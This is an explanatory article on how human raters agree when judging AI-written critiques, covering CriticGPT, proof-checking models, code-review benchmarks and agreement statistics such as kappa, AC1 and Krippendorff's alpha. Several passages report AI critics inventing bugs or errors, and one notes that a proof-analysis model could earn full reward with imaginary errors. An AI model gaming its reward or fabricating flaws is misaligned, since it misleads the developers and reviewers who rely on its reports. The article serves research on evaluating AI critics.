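# Inter-rater agreement among humans judging AI-written critiques

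## What raters are asked about an AI-written critique

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same items independently give the same answers. Researchers measure it wherever they use human judgement as data, such as in medical diagnosis and exam marking, and have recently begun measuring it for AI-written critiques.

A critique is a text that alleges one or more flaws in a piece of work, such as a program, a proof, a student's essay or a research paper. AI models sometimes describe flaws that do not exist, so much of a rater's job is to check whether the alleged flaws are real.

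In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to critique short summaries to help people judge them. Such critiques have since become routine in some fields. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) a day. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that the organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 main-track submissions.

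### What the ratings are for

One use of the ratings is to train the critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human ratings to train CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques code. They sampled several critiques of the same program, had people rate them, trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings, and adjusted the critic until it wrote critiques that the reward model scored highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, passes on the raters' habits along with their knowledge. If raters tend to accept invented bugs, training rewards the critic for inventing them.

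What people are asked to rate matters. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to analyse mathematical proofs by listing the errors and then giving the proof a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded it for using the right format and for coming close to an expert's mark, so a model could get the full reward with the right mark and a list of imaginary errors. They therefore had mathematical experts also score the analyses 0, 0.5 or 1 on whether the errors were real and justified the mark. They trained another model to predict those scores and multiplied the reward by its score, so an analysis with the right mark but a score of 0 received no reward.

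The other use of human ratings is to measure how often a critic is right, or whether a new version improves on the old one. Rating is slow work. The 45 scientists whom Kim and colleagues recruited spent 469 hours on the reviews of 82 papers. Research teams therefore often have an AI judge do most of the rating and use a small human sample to check the judge. For *CR-Bench-v2*, a benchmark for AI code reviewers, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had three expert developers label 60 comments for this purpose.

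### Who the raters are

Many raters are paid contractors who have general skills for the task but do not specialise in the subject of the item. McAleese and colleagues drew theirs from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the task. That is enough to read most short programs, but not always enough to know the library a program relies on.

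Domain experts are raters chosen for their specialist knowledge of the work under critique. Kim and colleagues matched 45 scientists to papers by subfield, and 23 of them were faculty members. Teachers are the natural experts for comments on English learners' essays, and Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) hired four with at least nine years in the classroom for *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*. But the two raters in *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), another study of essay feedback, were algorithm engineers with master's degrees who had passed an English test for college students.

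Most of these panels leave out the author of the work. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) object in *CodeReviewBench* that the author of a code change, not an outside expert, decides what gets fixed. Their benchmark mostly avoids asking anybody and counts a comment as useful if the developer later acted on it.

Researchers pay a second rater to judge the same critiques because a single set of ratings cannot show whether another competent person would have given the same answers. Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if two people consistently give the same answers, we can infer that they understand the instructions alike and expect them to keep rating consistently.

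A sample is enough for that purpose. Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate the reviews of 27 of their 82 papers. In *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (2026), two coders practised on 20 pieces of feedback and resolved every discrepancy through discussion. They then separately coded a random fifth of the full set and split the remainder between them. McAleese and colleagues also had more experienced reviewers check a share of each contractor's work, using the contractor's written reasons. This is useful for quality control but does not replace an independent second rating, because reading the contractor's reasons can influence the reviewer's judgment.

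### Forms of rating

In the simplest case, raters give a critique a yes/no label. Saunders and colleagues showed labelers a question, an answer and a critique, and asked whether the critique was valid and helpful. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique, which objected that the setting was a video game, was labeled yes. Coyne and colleagues asked teachers separate yes/no questions, including whether the correction was valid and whether the comment was factually correct, and also had them rate quality on a scale.

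A scale from 1 to 7 leaves room for doubt. On McAleese and colleagues' form the contractor marks each critique on six points:

- whether it points out a bug described to the contractor beforehand
- whether it misses any clear and severe problem
- whether it contains a nitpick, meaning a small, unhelpful complaint
- whether it contains a fake problem
- how concise it is
- how good it is overall, compared with the other critiques on the screen

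For the first four questions, a 4 means "I'm unsure", so the number measures confidence more than amount. A 6 for fake problems means the contractor is fairly sure there is at least one. Two contractors who mark 5 and 7 give different answers but lean the same way.

Raters can also choose between critiques. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, the two engineers said which of two pieces of feedback they preferred. McAleese and colleagues instead inferred preferences from scores. Their contractors saw four critiques of the same program side by side, and if critique A got a 1 for comprehensiveness and critique B got a 2, B counted as more comprehensive. The researchers chose this method over comparing raw scores across tasks because people rate more consistently within one comparison. A strict rater and a lenient one can rank the same critiques in the same order even if their scores differ. However,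 a preference alone doesn't show whether either critique was good.

All of these can apply to a whole critique, but a critique may contain one sound point and three bad ones. Kim and colleagues therefore had their scientists label each criticism separately, defining a criticism as a single objection to one aspect of a paper. The scientist first decides whether the criticism is correct, meaning that the issue exists in the paper and the criticism states it clearly. Scientists rate significance, on three levels, only for criticisms they called correct, and they judge whether the evidence offered is sufficient only for those they rated at least marginally significant. This order makes sense because there is little point in rating the importance of a misreading, but it means that two scientists can be compared on significance only where both called the criticism correct.

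### Three kinds of question

Behind these forms lie three kinds of question, and they put quite different demands on a rater. An example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of CriticGPT, brings out the difference. The task was to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution put the path into its full form and looked at how it began. Slightly simplified:

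```python
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
```

This check compares characters without checking where a directory name ends. The function therefore opens `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, which is outside `/safedir`, because its path begins with the same eight characters. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, can also bypass the check if it is inside `/safedir` and points to something outside. CriticGPT's comment covered both problems and recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths directory by directory.

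Take a short critique that consists of this comment alone, and a long critique that adds a complaint about error messages: the function prints details of unexpected errors, which might reveal something sensitive. (CriticGPT did make both points in the full version that McAleese and colleagues published. They remark that it overstated the severity of the lesser issues.)

In a **mention** question, the rater judges whether a critique points out a reference flaw, which is a flaw known in advance and described to the rater. Suppose the rater is told, before seeing either critique, that the check accepts any directory whose name starts with "safedir". Both the short critique and the long one point this out, and the rater can confirm that by comparing each critique with the description, without running any code. Researchers obtain reference flaws by having people plant them, as McAleese and colleagues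 did, or by using bugs that developers later found and fixed, as Pereira and colleagues did.

The answer is less clear when a critique warns only about symbolic links, or calls the path check insecure without giving a reason. Whether it counts as mentioning the bug then depends on the instructions. Pereira and colleagues wrote two versions for the AI judges in their benchmark. The strict version requires the same defect, edge case, wrong behaviour or logical flaw, while the lenient one gives credit to comments that are "meaningfully related" to the bug. Without such a rule, human raters will each decide for themselves what counts. A mention question also doesn't cover the rest of the critique, so the long critique would still get a yes if its complaint about error messages were nonsense.

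**Correctness.** Raters may be asked whether a flaw that the critique alleges is real. They can no longer answer from the description, which covers neither symbolic links nor error messages, so they have to investigate. To check the claim about links, a rater must know or test that `os.path.abspath` normalizes a path without following links. A careful rater may also try the recommended repair and find that `os.path.commonpath`, applied to the same paths, rejects `/safedir_old` but still accepts the link. The comment then identifies a real flaw but recommends an incomplete repair, so it is unclear whether to call it correct. Zhang and colleagues let their raters answer "partially" for factual accuracy, which helps, although two raters may choose it for different reasons.

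The complaint about error messages is harder to judge. The function does print the details, but whether that exposes anything depends on who reads the output, which the task does not specify. One contractor could mark the complaint as a fake problem and another as a real one, even if both read the program correctly. McAleese and colleagues expected this kind of trouble when raters have no reference flaw to go by, because critiques can make obscure claims that a contractor struggles to check and can miss important problems that the contractor also misses.

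**Quality.** A quality question is how important, useful or good a critique is, or which of two is better. Is the long critique better than the short one? It covers more, and it takes longer to read and check. Trębacz and colleagues wrote down the trade-off for their own code reviewer. A comment is worth making to the extent that it has a high value of

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

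where the $P$ terms are the probabilities that the comment is right or wrong, $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct warning spares the developer, and the other two are the costs of checking the comment and of a false alarm. The value can be negative even for a true comment. Their example is a spelling mistake in a comment in somebody's private research notebook.

Suppose two raters both think the complaint about error messages is 80% likely to be right, and that it takes five minutes to check and wastes another five if it is a false alarm. One rater imagines a public website, where fixing the problem saves an hour. The complaint is then worth 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 42 minutes, so this rater prefers the long critique. The other imagines a script that only its author will run, where the fix saves two minutes. The same calculation gives −4.4 minutes, so this rater prefers the short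 critique. The raters agree on every fact about the code but have different priorities, as real teams do. Zhang and colleagues say that the usefulness of a review comment is partly a private judgement by the code's author, who may already know about the issue or have more pressing work. Coyne and colleagues similarly say that some disagreements among teachers may reflect different views of teaching rather than carelessness.

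Many real forms mix these kinds of question. When Saunders and colleagues asked for one yes or no on "valid and helpful", a no could mean that the critique was false or that it was true but unhelpful. In Pereira and colleagues' study, developers labelled each comment Bug Hit if it identified the known bug, Valid Suggestion if it was useful but concerned something else, or Noise. In one example, the known bug is a crash when Django, a web framework, deletes a database index. The AI reviewer's comment, which was labelled Noise, concerned a different file and warned that some of the syntax would fail on very old versions of Python. In the instructions for the strict AI judge, Noise covers incorrect analysis, irrelevance, speculation and advice nobody can act on, so we can't tell from the label alone which fault the developer had in mind. If a colleague had chosen Valid Suggestion, the two might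 have disagreed about whether the syntax would fail, or only about whether those versions still matter.

### Agreement and validity

Whatever question raters are asked, they can agree without their ratings being valid, meaning right. Artstein and Poesio treat consistent ratings as a precondition for showing validity but warn that they cannot guarantee it, since two observers may "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". This could easily happen with the file check. Programmers learn early that an attacker can climb out of a directory by putting `..` in a path, so two contractors may both see that `os.path.abspath` removes the dots, conclude that the check is sound, and mark CriticGPT's comment as a fake problem. They agree, but the function still opens `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`. If they had disagreed, a researcher would at least have known to look again. Giving raters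 a reference flaw guards against this mistake, but somebody has to write the description of the flaw, and raters can still agree that a critique matches the description when the description is wrong.

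## How agreement is calculated, and why the statistics can disagree

Agreement can be calculated without knowing whether the raters are right. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 critiques "correct" or "incorrect", and their labels match on 86. How good that is depends on how often they used each label, and statisticians still disagree about how to allow for this. The dispute matters here because most critiques from a competent AI critic are correct, and the usual statistics diverge when one label is much more common than the other.

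### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the simplest measure:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{critiques on which both raters give the same answer}}{\text{critiques that both raters judged}}$$

Percent agreement here is 86%. James (2026) recommends it as a baseline in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research, but warns that it can overstate reliability because raters sometimes match by luck. Two people who choose labels by flipping coins would agree half the time, and two who label nine in ten critiques "correct" without reading them would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

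Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in *A coefficient of agreement for nominal scales* (1960) to discount agreement of this sort:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \pi_A \pi_B + (1-\pi_A)(1-\pi_B)$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the shares of critiques that raters A and B call correct. The baseline $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if both raters kept to those shares but handed out their labels without regard to the critique. Kappa is then the fraction of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters actually covered. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they do no better than the baseline and negative if they do worse.

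Two sets of 100 critiques show what the correction does. The raters agree on 86 critiques in each.

| | Both say "correct" | Both say "incorrect" | Only A says "correct" | Only B says "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided set | 82 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Even set | 43 | 43 | 7 | 7 |

In the even set, each rater calls 50 critiques correct, so $p_e$ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and kappa is (0.86 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.72. In the lopsided set, each rater calls 89 correct, so $p_e$ = 0.89² + 0.11² = 0.804 and kappa is (0.86 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or about 0.28.

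### The kappa paradox

The difference comes entirely from prevalence, or how common each answer is. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990), and researchers now call it the kappa paradox. It occurs when nearly everything gets the same label. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) had two people mark whether each of 500 software issues contained a summary. Nearly all the issues did. The annotators agreed on 96.6% of them, but kappa was close to zero.

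Kappa is exactly zero if one rater gives the same answer for every item. If rater A calls every critique correct, the two raters agree whenever rater B says "correct". The baseline predicts the same rate of agreement, so $p_o$ and $p_e$ are equal, however high they are. This happened on several subsets of the data in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where annotators checked an AI system's output. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), kappa was 0.00 for one attribute even though raters agreed on 13 of 14 models.

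Even short of that extreme, kappa is unstable. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that as expected agreement approaches observed agreement, a small change in either changes kappa a lot. If both raters in the lopsided set say "incorrect" on six critiques instead of four, and both say "correct" on 80 instead of 82, percent agreement is still 86%, but kappa rises to 0.38. If four of those six joint "incorrect" labels become joint "correct" labels, leaving two "incorrect" and 84 "correct", percent agreement stays the same but kappa drops to 0.15.

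### The case for AC1, and against it

Kilem Gwet, a statistician, thinks the fault lies in Cohen's baseline. Expected agreement of 80% amounts to supposing that the raters could have labelled the whole lopsided set without looking at it, and real raters know the answer for most items and guess on a few. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, therefore counts agreement as chance only where at least one rater guesses. A guess is a fair coin flip, so it matches the other rater's answer half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it from the spread of their answers. If nearly every answer is the same, there can't have been much coin flipping, because coin flips would have produced more of the other answer. His estimate is $4\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average of $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$. It is 1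 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. Half of that is the baseline for his coefficient, AC1:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

For the even set, the baseline is 0.5, the same as for kappa, so AC1 is also 0.72. For the lopsided set, the baseline is 2 × 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.196, and AC1 is (0.86 − 0.196)/(1 − 0.196) = 0.83.

Gwet has a good argument for preferring AC1. Take two raters who each judge any critique rightly 90% of the time and whose mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time, whatever share of the critiques is correct. By Gwet's formulas, their kappa is 0.64 if half the critiques are correct and 0.25 if 95% are, even though the raters are equally accurate in both cases. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) also cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in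 which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several forms of kappa, and on that ground they recommend it for small samples with skewed answers. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, go further and suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate.

The raters in Gwet's argument are as skilled as before, but their "incorrect" labels are much less likely to be right. When half the critiques are correct, 90% of the "incorrect" labels are right. When 95% of the critiques are correct, only 32% are right, and the rest are mistakes about correct critiques. This makes the labels worse data for finding flaws that a critic invented. The lower kappa reflects that, but AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76.

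Vach and Gerke (2023) raise a similar objection in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, pointing out that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the rate at which two raters with the same habits would *disagree* if they answered independently. For the lopsided set, 0.196 is 1 − 0.804. This baseline shrinks as one answer becomes more dominant, so for a fixed percent agreement, AC1 rises while kappa falls. The two raters who label 90% of critiques "correct" without reading them get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. Vach and Gerke also work out the worst case, in which each rater rejects 10 critiques in 100 and they never reject the same one. The raters then agree on 80, the lowest agreement possible with those rejection rates, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

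The weak point of AC1 is Gwet's assumption that raters guess as if flipping a coin. That is reasonable for a rater who can't decide between two answers, but a tired contractor may click "correct" on every hard critique. Those guesses don't spread the answers out, so Gwet's formula counts them as informed judgments. Gwet tested AC1 against other coefficients and found it the least biased, but Vach and Gerke object that he measured bias against a "true" value defined by the same guessing model, so AC1 was bound to do best.

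In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people as having or not having a trait. Both say yes for 118 people, and they disagree on the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, and AC1 is 0.94, but the older chance-corrected coefficient that Gwet computes is −0.03. He finds this contrary to intuition, since raters like these should count as reliable. But the raters never both said no for the same person, so if the goal was to find people without the trait, there is no evidence here that they can agree on who those people are.

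### Agreement on the rare answer

It therefore helps to look at the rare answer directly. If both raters say "incorrect" on $d$ critiques and split on $s$ critiques, then

$$\text{agreement on "incorrect"} = \frac{2d}{2d + s}$$

This is the chance that, for an "incorrect" label picked at random, the other rater also said "incorrect". The lopsided set has 22 "incorrect" labels, and 8 of them have a match, so the figure is 8/22, or 36%. In the second part of *High agreement but low kappa*, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting such a figure for each answer.

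| | Lopsided set | Even set |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Agreement on "correct" | 92% | 86% |
| Agreement on "incorrect" | 36% | 86% |

The 36% also helps explain the low kappa. If raters each labeled 11% of critiques "incorrect" at random, they would match on 11% of those labels. The observed 36% is 0.28 of the way from 11% to 100%, and kappa is also 0.28. These two values are always equal when both raters use the answer equally often, so in that case kappa is agreement on the rare answer, corrected for chance.

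The drawback is that the figure rests on very few critiques, in this case four joint rejections. But readers can see this from the counts, whereas they could easily overlook it in a coefficient. In the variants of the lopsided set above, agreement on "incorrect" rises from 22% with two joint rejections to 46% with six, while AC1 falls slightly, from 0.83 to 0.82.

The best statistic depends on what the ratings are for. If a company only wants a rough estimate of the share of its critic's comments that are right, a few disputed labels in a hundred matter little, and percent agreement gives it most of the information it needs. If it wants to train the critic to stop inventing flaws, it needs raters who reject the same critiques, and a high AC1 is no evidence that they do.

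### Scales, larger panels and missing ratings

Kappa in its basic form treats every disagreement alike, which is too harsh for a scale. Suppose two raters grade the importance of 100 critiques as high, medium or low:

| | B: high | B: medium | B: low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: high** | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| **A: medium** | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| **A: low** | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The two raters agree on 60 of the 100 items, and ordinary kappa is 0.33. But 36 of the 40 disagreements are only one step apart, and Cohen's *Weighted kappa* (1968) allows partial credit for such cases. Kappa rises to 0.43 with half credit for a one-step difference (linear weights), and to 0.53 with three-quarters credit (the common quadratic weights on a three-point scale). A weighted kappa therefore means little unless the researchers state the weights. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters' disagreements on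 ease of access were consistently one level apart, and the quadratic kappa was 0.912, higher than the ordinary kappa.

Fleiss' kappa, from *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971), is for studies with more than two raters. It uses the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer on each critique. If two of three contractors say "correct" and the third says "incorrect", one pair in three matches. The average of these shares over all critiques replaces $p_o$, and the baseline comes from the overall frequency of each answer. Different people can rate different critiques, but every critique needs the same number of raters. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between individual raters, so adding raters does not in itself raise it, even though an average over more raters is steadier.

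Panels of contractors are rarely so tidy. Some people leave halfway, and a few critiques get five ratings while others get two. Krippendorff's alpha copes with this, and with scales as well:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. In *MedTutor*, Jang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) had radiologists score AI-written teaching material from 1 to 5, then merged the scores into three levels and squared the differences between them. Alpha ranged from 0.048 for the quality of multiple-choice questions to 0.661 for one model's textbook summaries. Prevalence affects alpha much as it affects kappa. For the lopsided set of critiques, alpha is 0.29.

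### Preferences and ties

If raters choose the better of two critiques and the order on the screen is random, each position should win about half the time. Expected agreement is then 0.5, and for an agreement rate $a$,

$$\kappa = \frac{a - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2a - 1$$

When two raters each answer "yes" to a yes/no question half the time, kappa and AC1 are equal because they use the same baseline for chance agreement. Agreement of 75% then gives 0.50 on both statistics, and agreement of 72% gives 0.44. If the raters instead each answer "yes" only 12% of the time and agree 88% of the time, kappa is 0.43, almost the same as for 72% agreement in the first case, but AC1 is 0.85.

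The formula depends on labelling each choice by its position, left or right. A researcher could instead label each choice by whether the rater preferred the new critic or the old one. If two raters agree 80% of the time and each prefers the new critic 85% of the time, the same choices give a kappa of 0.60 with position labels and 0.22 with critic labels. Both calculations are valid, but only the first is comparable with $2a - 1$.

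Ties cause more trouble. They are common when researchers infer preferences from scores, as McAleese and colleagues did, because a rater can easily give two critiques the same number. Say two raters agree on 80% of the pairs that neither of them tied, and at least one rater tied on 30% of all pairs. If the researchers settle each tie with a coin flip, those pairs match half the time, and overall agreement is

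$$0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.71$$

Kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.42 because raters choose at random when they have no preference. The 71% agreement rate therefore understates how well they agree when they do have one.

Dropping the tied pairs restores the 80%, but ties don't occur at random. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. Ties were most frequent between nearly even models, with a median share of 21.1%. Dropping them leaves the easier comparisons, and the paper calls the resulting estimates optimistic. A researcher can also count "tie" as a third answer. If both raters tied on 6 of every 100 pairs and only one did on another 24, agreement is then 56 + 6 = 62%. The same ratings can therefore yield 62%, 71% or 80%, so a preference figure is hard to interpret unless the paper reports the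 share of ties and how it handled them.

### How different the critiques are

Raters can easily choose between a critique that pinpoints a crash and one that misreads the program, but they struggle when two critiques report the same bug in slightly different words. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of clear comparisons and 55% of close ones. If four in five comparisons in a study are clear, they agree on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 55% = 83% overall. If only one in five is clear, they agree on 62%.

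*ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, shows how steeply agreement can rise with the gap in quality. It compares human choices with an automated judge's scores. The two agreed little more often than chance when the judge scored the slides less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when the gap was over ten points. Human annotators agreed with one another on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one of them had judged. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight raters chose which caption fitted its picture better, with average agreement of 95% and a kappa of 0.85. The paper attributes this partly to many of the pairs being far apart in underlying quality.

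Comparing preference agreement across studies is risky because some pairs of critiques are harder to tell apart than others. One study may compare a strong critic with a weak one, while another may compare two versions of the same model that are a few weeks of training apart. The second will usually report lower agreement, even with better raters. Correctness questions have the same problem, since blatant misreadings are easier to judge than borderline complaints.

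### "Fair", "moderate" and other labels

Papers often describe their coefficient with a word from the scale that Landis and Koch published in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977). A kappa up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. James notes that not all researchers accept the thresholds, and Zec and colleagues use a cruder scheme in which anything under 0.4 indicates discordance. The lopsided set's kappa of 0.28 therefore counts as discordance under their scheme but as "fair" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

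Landis and Koch's labels are even more misleading when applied to AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that one pair of clinicians rating personality disorders had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which is "substantial". Agreement in Kim and colleagues' ratings of correctness is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke object that Landis and Koch devised the scale for kappa and that AC1 is nearly always higher. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review for radiologists, also calls it inappropriate to apply the scale to AC1.

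A confidence interval is more useful than a label such as "moderate". With 100 critiques, the 95% interval around the even set's kappa of 0.72 runs from about 0.58 to 0.86. The lopsided set's interval runs from about 0 to 0.56, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to the upper part of the "moderate" range.

### Comparing a correctness question with a quality question

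This matters when asking whether raters agree more about the existence of a flaw than about the quality of a critique. Suppose a paper reports 86% agreement on correctness, with the counts from the lopsided set, and 60% on importance, with the counts from the three-level table. Those percentages alone would not show that importance is far more subjective. A few rules help readers avoid reading too much into such a gap.

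A comparison of agreement on two questions should use the same raters and critiques for both, as far as the form allows. When the form doesn't allow this, as with significance on the form that Kim and colleagues used, the paper should state which critiques the comparison leaves out, because no formula can correct for their absence.

Percent agreement depends partly on how many answers a question offers, so both questions should have the same number before researchers compare their percentages. Two raters guessing evenly would match half the time with two answers, a third of the time with three, and a seventh of the time with seven. The effect is larger with more raters. In *SocialArena* (2026), all three annotators chose the same one of four labels in 39.18% of cases, well above the 6.25% expected from random guessing. For the importance ratings above, merging "medium" and "low" raises agreement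 from 60% to 72%, while merging "high" and "medium" raises it to 84%. These merges shrink the gap with correctness from 26 points to 14 and 2, respectively. Researchers should therefore decide which ratings to merge based on what the ratings mean, before seeing the results, and report what the other merge would have given.

Researchers can compare agreement on preferences and ratings more fairly by converting the ratings into preferences. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) did this for judgements of images. All five annotators agreed on 42.4% of pairs, but they gave identical scores on a five-level scale to only 5.7% of images. After the researchers converted the scores into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for the direct preferences and 0.306 for the converted scores. Agreement was still higher for the direct preferences, but by much less than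 the raw percentages suggest.

Once the answers are matched, a report should give the same statistics for both questions, and more than one of them. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians check AI replies to people in crisis against criteria that were met about 5% of the time in one category and 90% in another. They gave AC1 alongside kappa to show that their conclusion did not depend on the coefficient. In the example here, the conclusion does depend on the coefficient. With "medium" and "low" merged, kappa is 0.44 for importance and 0.28 for correctness, so by kappa the raters agree more about importance. They agree more about correctness by AC1, which is 0.44 for importance and 0.83 for correctness, and by percent agreement, which is 72% and 86%. When the statistics conflict like this, the counts are the best guide. These raters seldom disagree about correctness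 because they seldom reject anything, but when one of them does reject a critique, the other usually doesn't.

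## Judging critiques of code against a known bug

Raters should agree more when the bug is known, because they don't have to work out whether it exists. McAleese and colleagues measured agreement under these conditions while training CriticGPT. Their results are the usual evidence for the view that people agree on whether a critique found a flaw but not on how good it is.

The study dates from June 2024. Its critics were GPT-4-family models, several generations behind the best models of late 2026, and they reviewed short pieces of code from single chatbot answers. Newer critics may make fewer but subtler mistakes, so the levels of agreement may not apply to them even if the pattern does.

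### Planting the bugs

The programs came from the questions and answers that OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT. The researchers kept answers that were at least half Python and took the largest block of code from each. Contractors then inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. This description became the reference flaw.

To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, contractors had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find. The team replaced the critic twice while collecting data, so contractors planted some bugs to get past ChatGPT and others to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

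The contractor who had planted a bug then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. If there were several planted bugs, the contractor marked whether each critique caught each one. OpenAI points out that the contractor could easily tell which critiques had caught the bug. Contractors' other judgements were less dependable. They typically scored their own critiques higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful or comprehensive than their own. When evaluating the finished critics, the researchers therefore had nobody rate their own critique.

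Planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own, so the researchers also used two sets of natural bugs. In the first set, an earlier contractor had given ChatGPT's code a low score and described a clear problem, and raters saw that description. These bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier to catch. The second set was a random sample of low-rated code answers from ChatGPT's training data. These had no bug descriptions, so the form had no mention question.

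### Agreement on the bug and on everything else

For the programs with planted bugs, McAleese and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for four of the questions on their form. Alpha was clearly highest for whether the critique caught the known bug, and lower for whether it missed a severe problem, contained a fake problem or contained a nitpick. The size of the gap is unclear because they published the values only as a chart without printed numbers. They suggest that contractors find the question about the known bug more straightforward because it is more objective.

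That can't be the whole explanation, because whether a critique contains a fake problem is also a question of fact. The code either has the alleged flaw or it doesn't. What sets the mention question apart is how little the rater has to find out. One of the samples that McAleese and colleagues published shows the difference. The task was to encrypt and decrypt a string. Slightly shortened and with clearer names, the encrypting half of a human programmer's answer was:

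```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES

def encrypt(message, key):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
    ciphertext, _ = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(message)
    return ciphertext, cipher.nonce
```

CriticGPT made two specific complaints. One was that the code discards the digest, a tag that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. The other was that the code should import from `Cryptodome`, supposedly the preferred name for the library pycryptodome, because the name `Crypto` can collide with an outdated library called pycrypto. The caption says at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but doesn't identify which.

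The complaint about the digest is right, and the one about the name is partly right. `Crypto` is the normal name for pycryptodome, and `Cryptodome` belongs to a sister package, pycryptodomex, so CriticGPT made up the preference for `Cryptodome`. But pycrypto also uses the name `Crypto`, and it and pycryptodome interfere with each other if both are installed. One contractor could call the naming problem fake because of the false detail, and another could call it real because of the conflict. A contractor who doesn't know these packages has to look them up or guess.

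Judging what a critique missed is no easier. In Python 3 the library encrypts only bytes, so this function fails on the text strings it was supposed to encrypt, and neither complaint mentions that. A contractor who runs the code will probably notice the failure and mark the critique as missing a severe problem, while one who only reads the code may not.

Judging whether a complaint is a nitpick takes taste as well as knowledge. In the earlier file-path example, CriticGPT also complained that the function opens files only for reading, which ignores users who need to write. The task didn't say what the files were for, so a contractor could call that complaint a nitpick, a fake problem or a fair point.

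The length of the critiques probably explains little of the gap, even though the form asks whether a critique has *at least one* fake problem and CriticGPT made about four points per critique in its standard setting, which gave raters four chances to disagree. Suppose two raters check each point separately. Both call it real 85% of the time, both call it fake 5% of the time, and they split on the other 10%, with each rater saying "fake" in half of those cases. They agree on 90% of points, and kappa is 0.44. If the points are independent, their agreement on whether a four-point critique contains a fake problem falls to 73%, but kappa only falls to 0.41. Alpha corrects for chance in much the same way, so length probably has little effect on it either. The difficulty of checking each claim is a more likely explanation.

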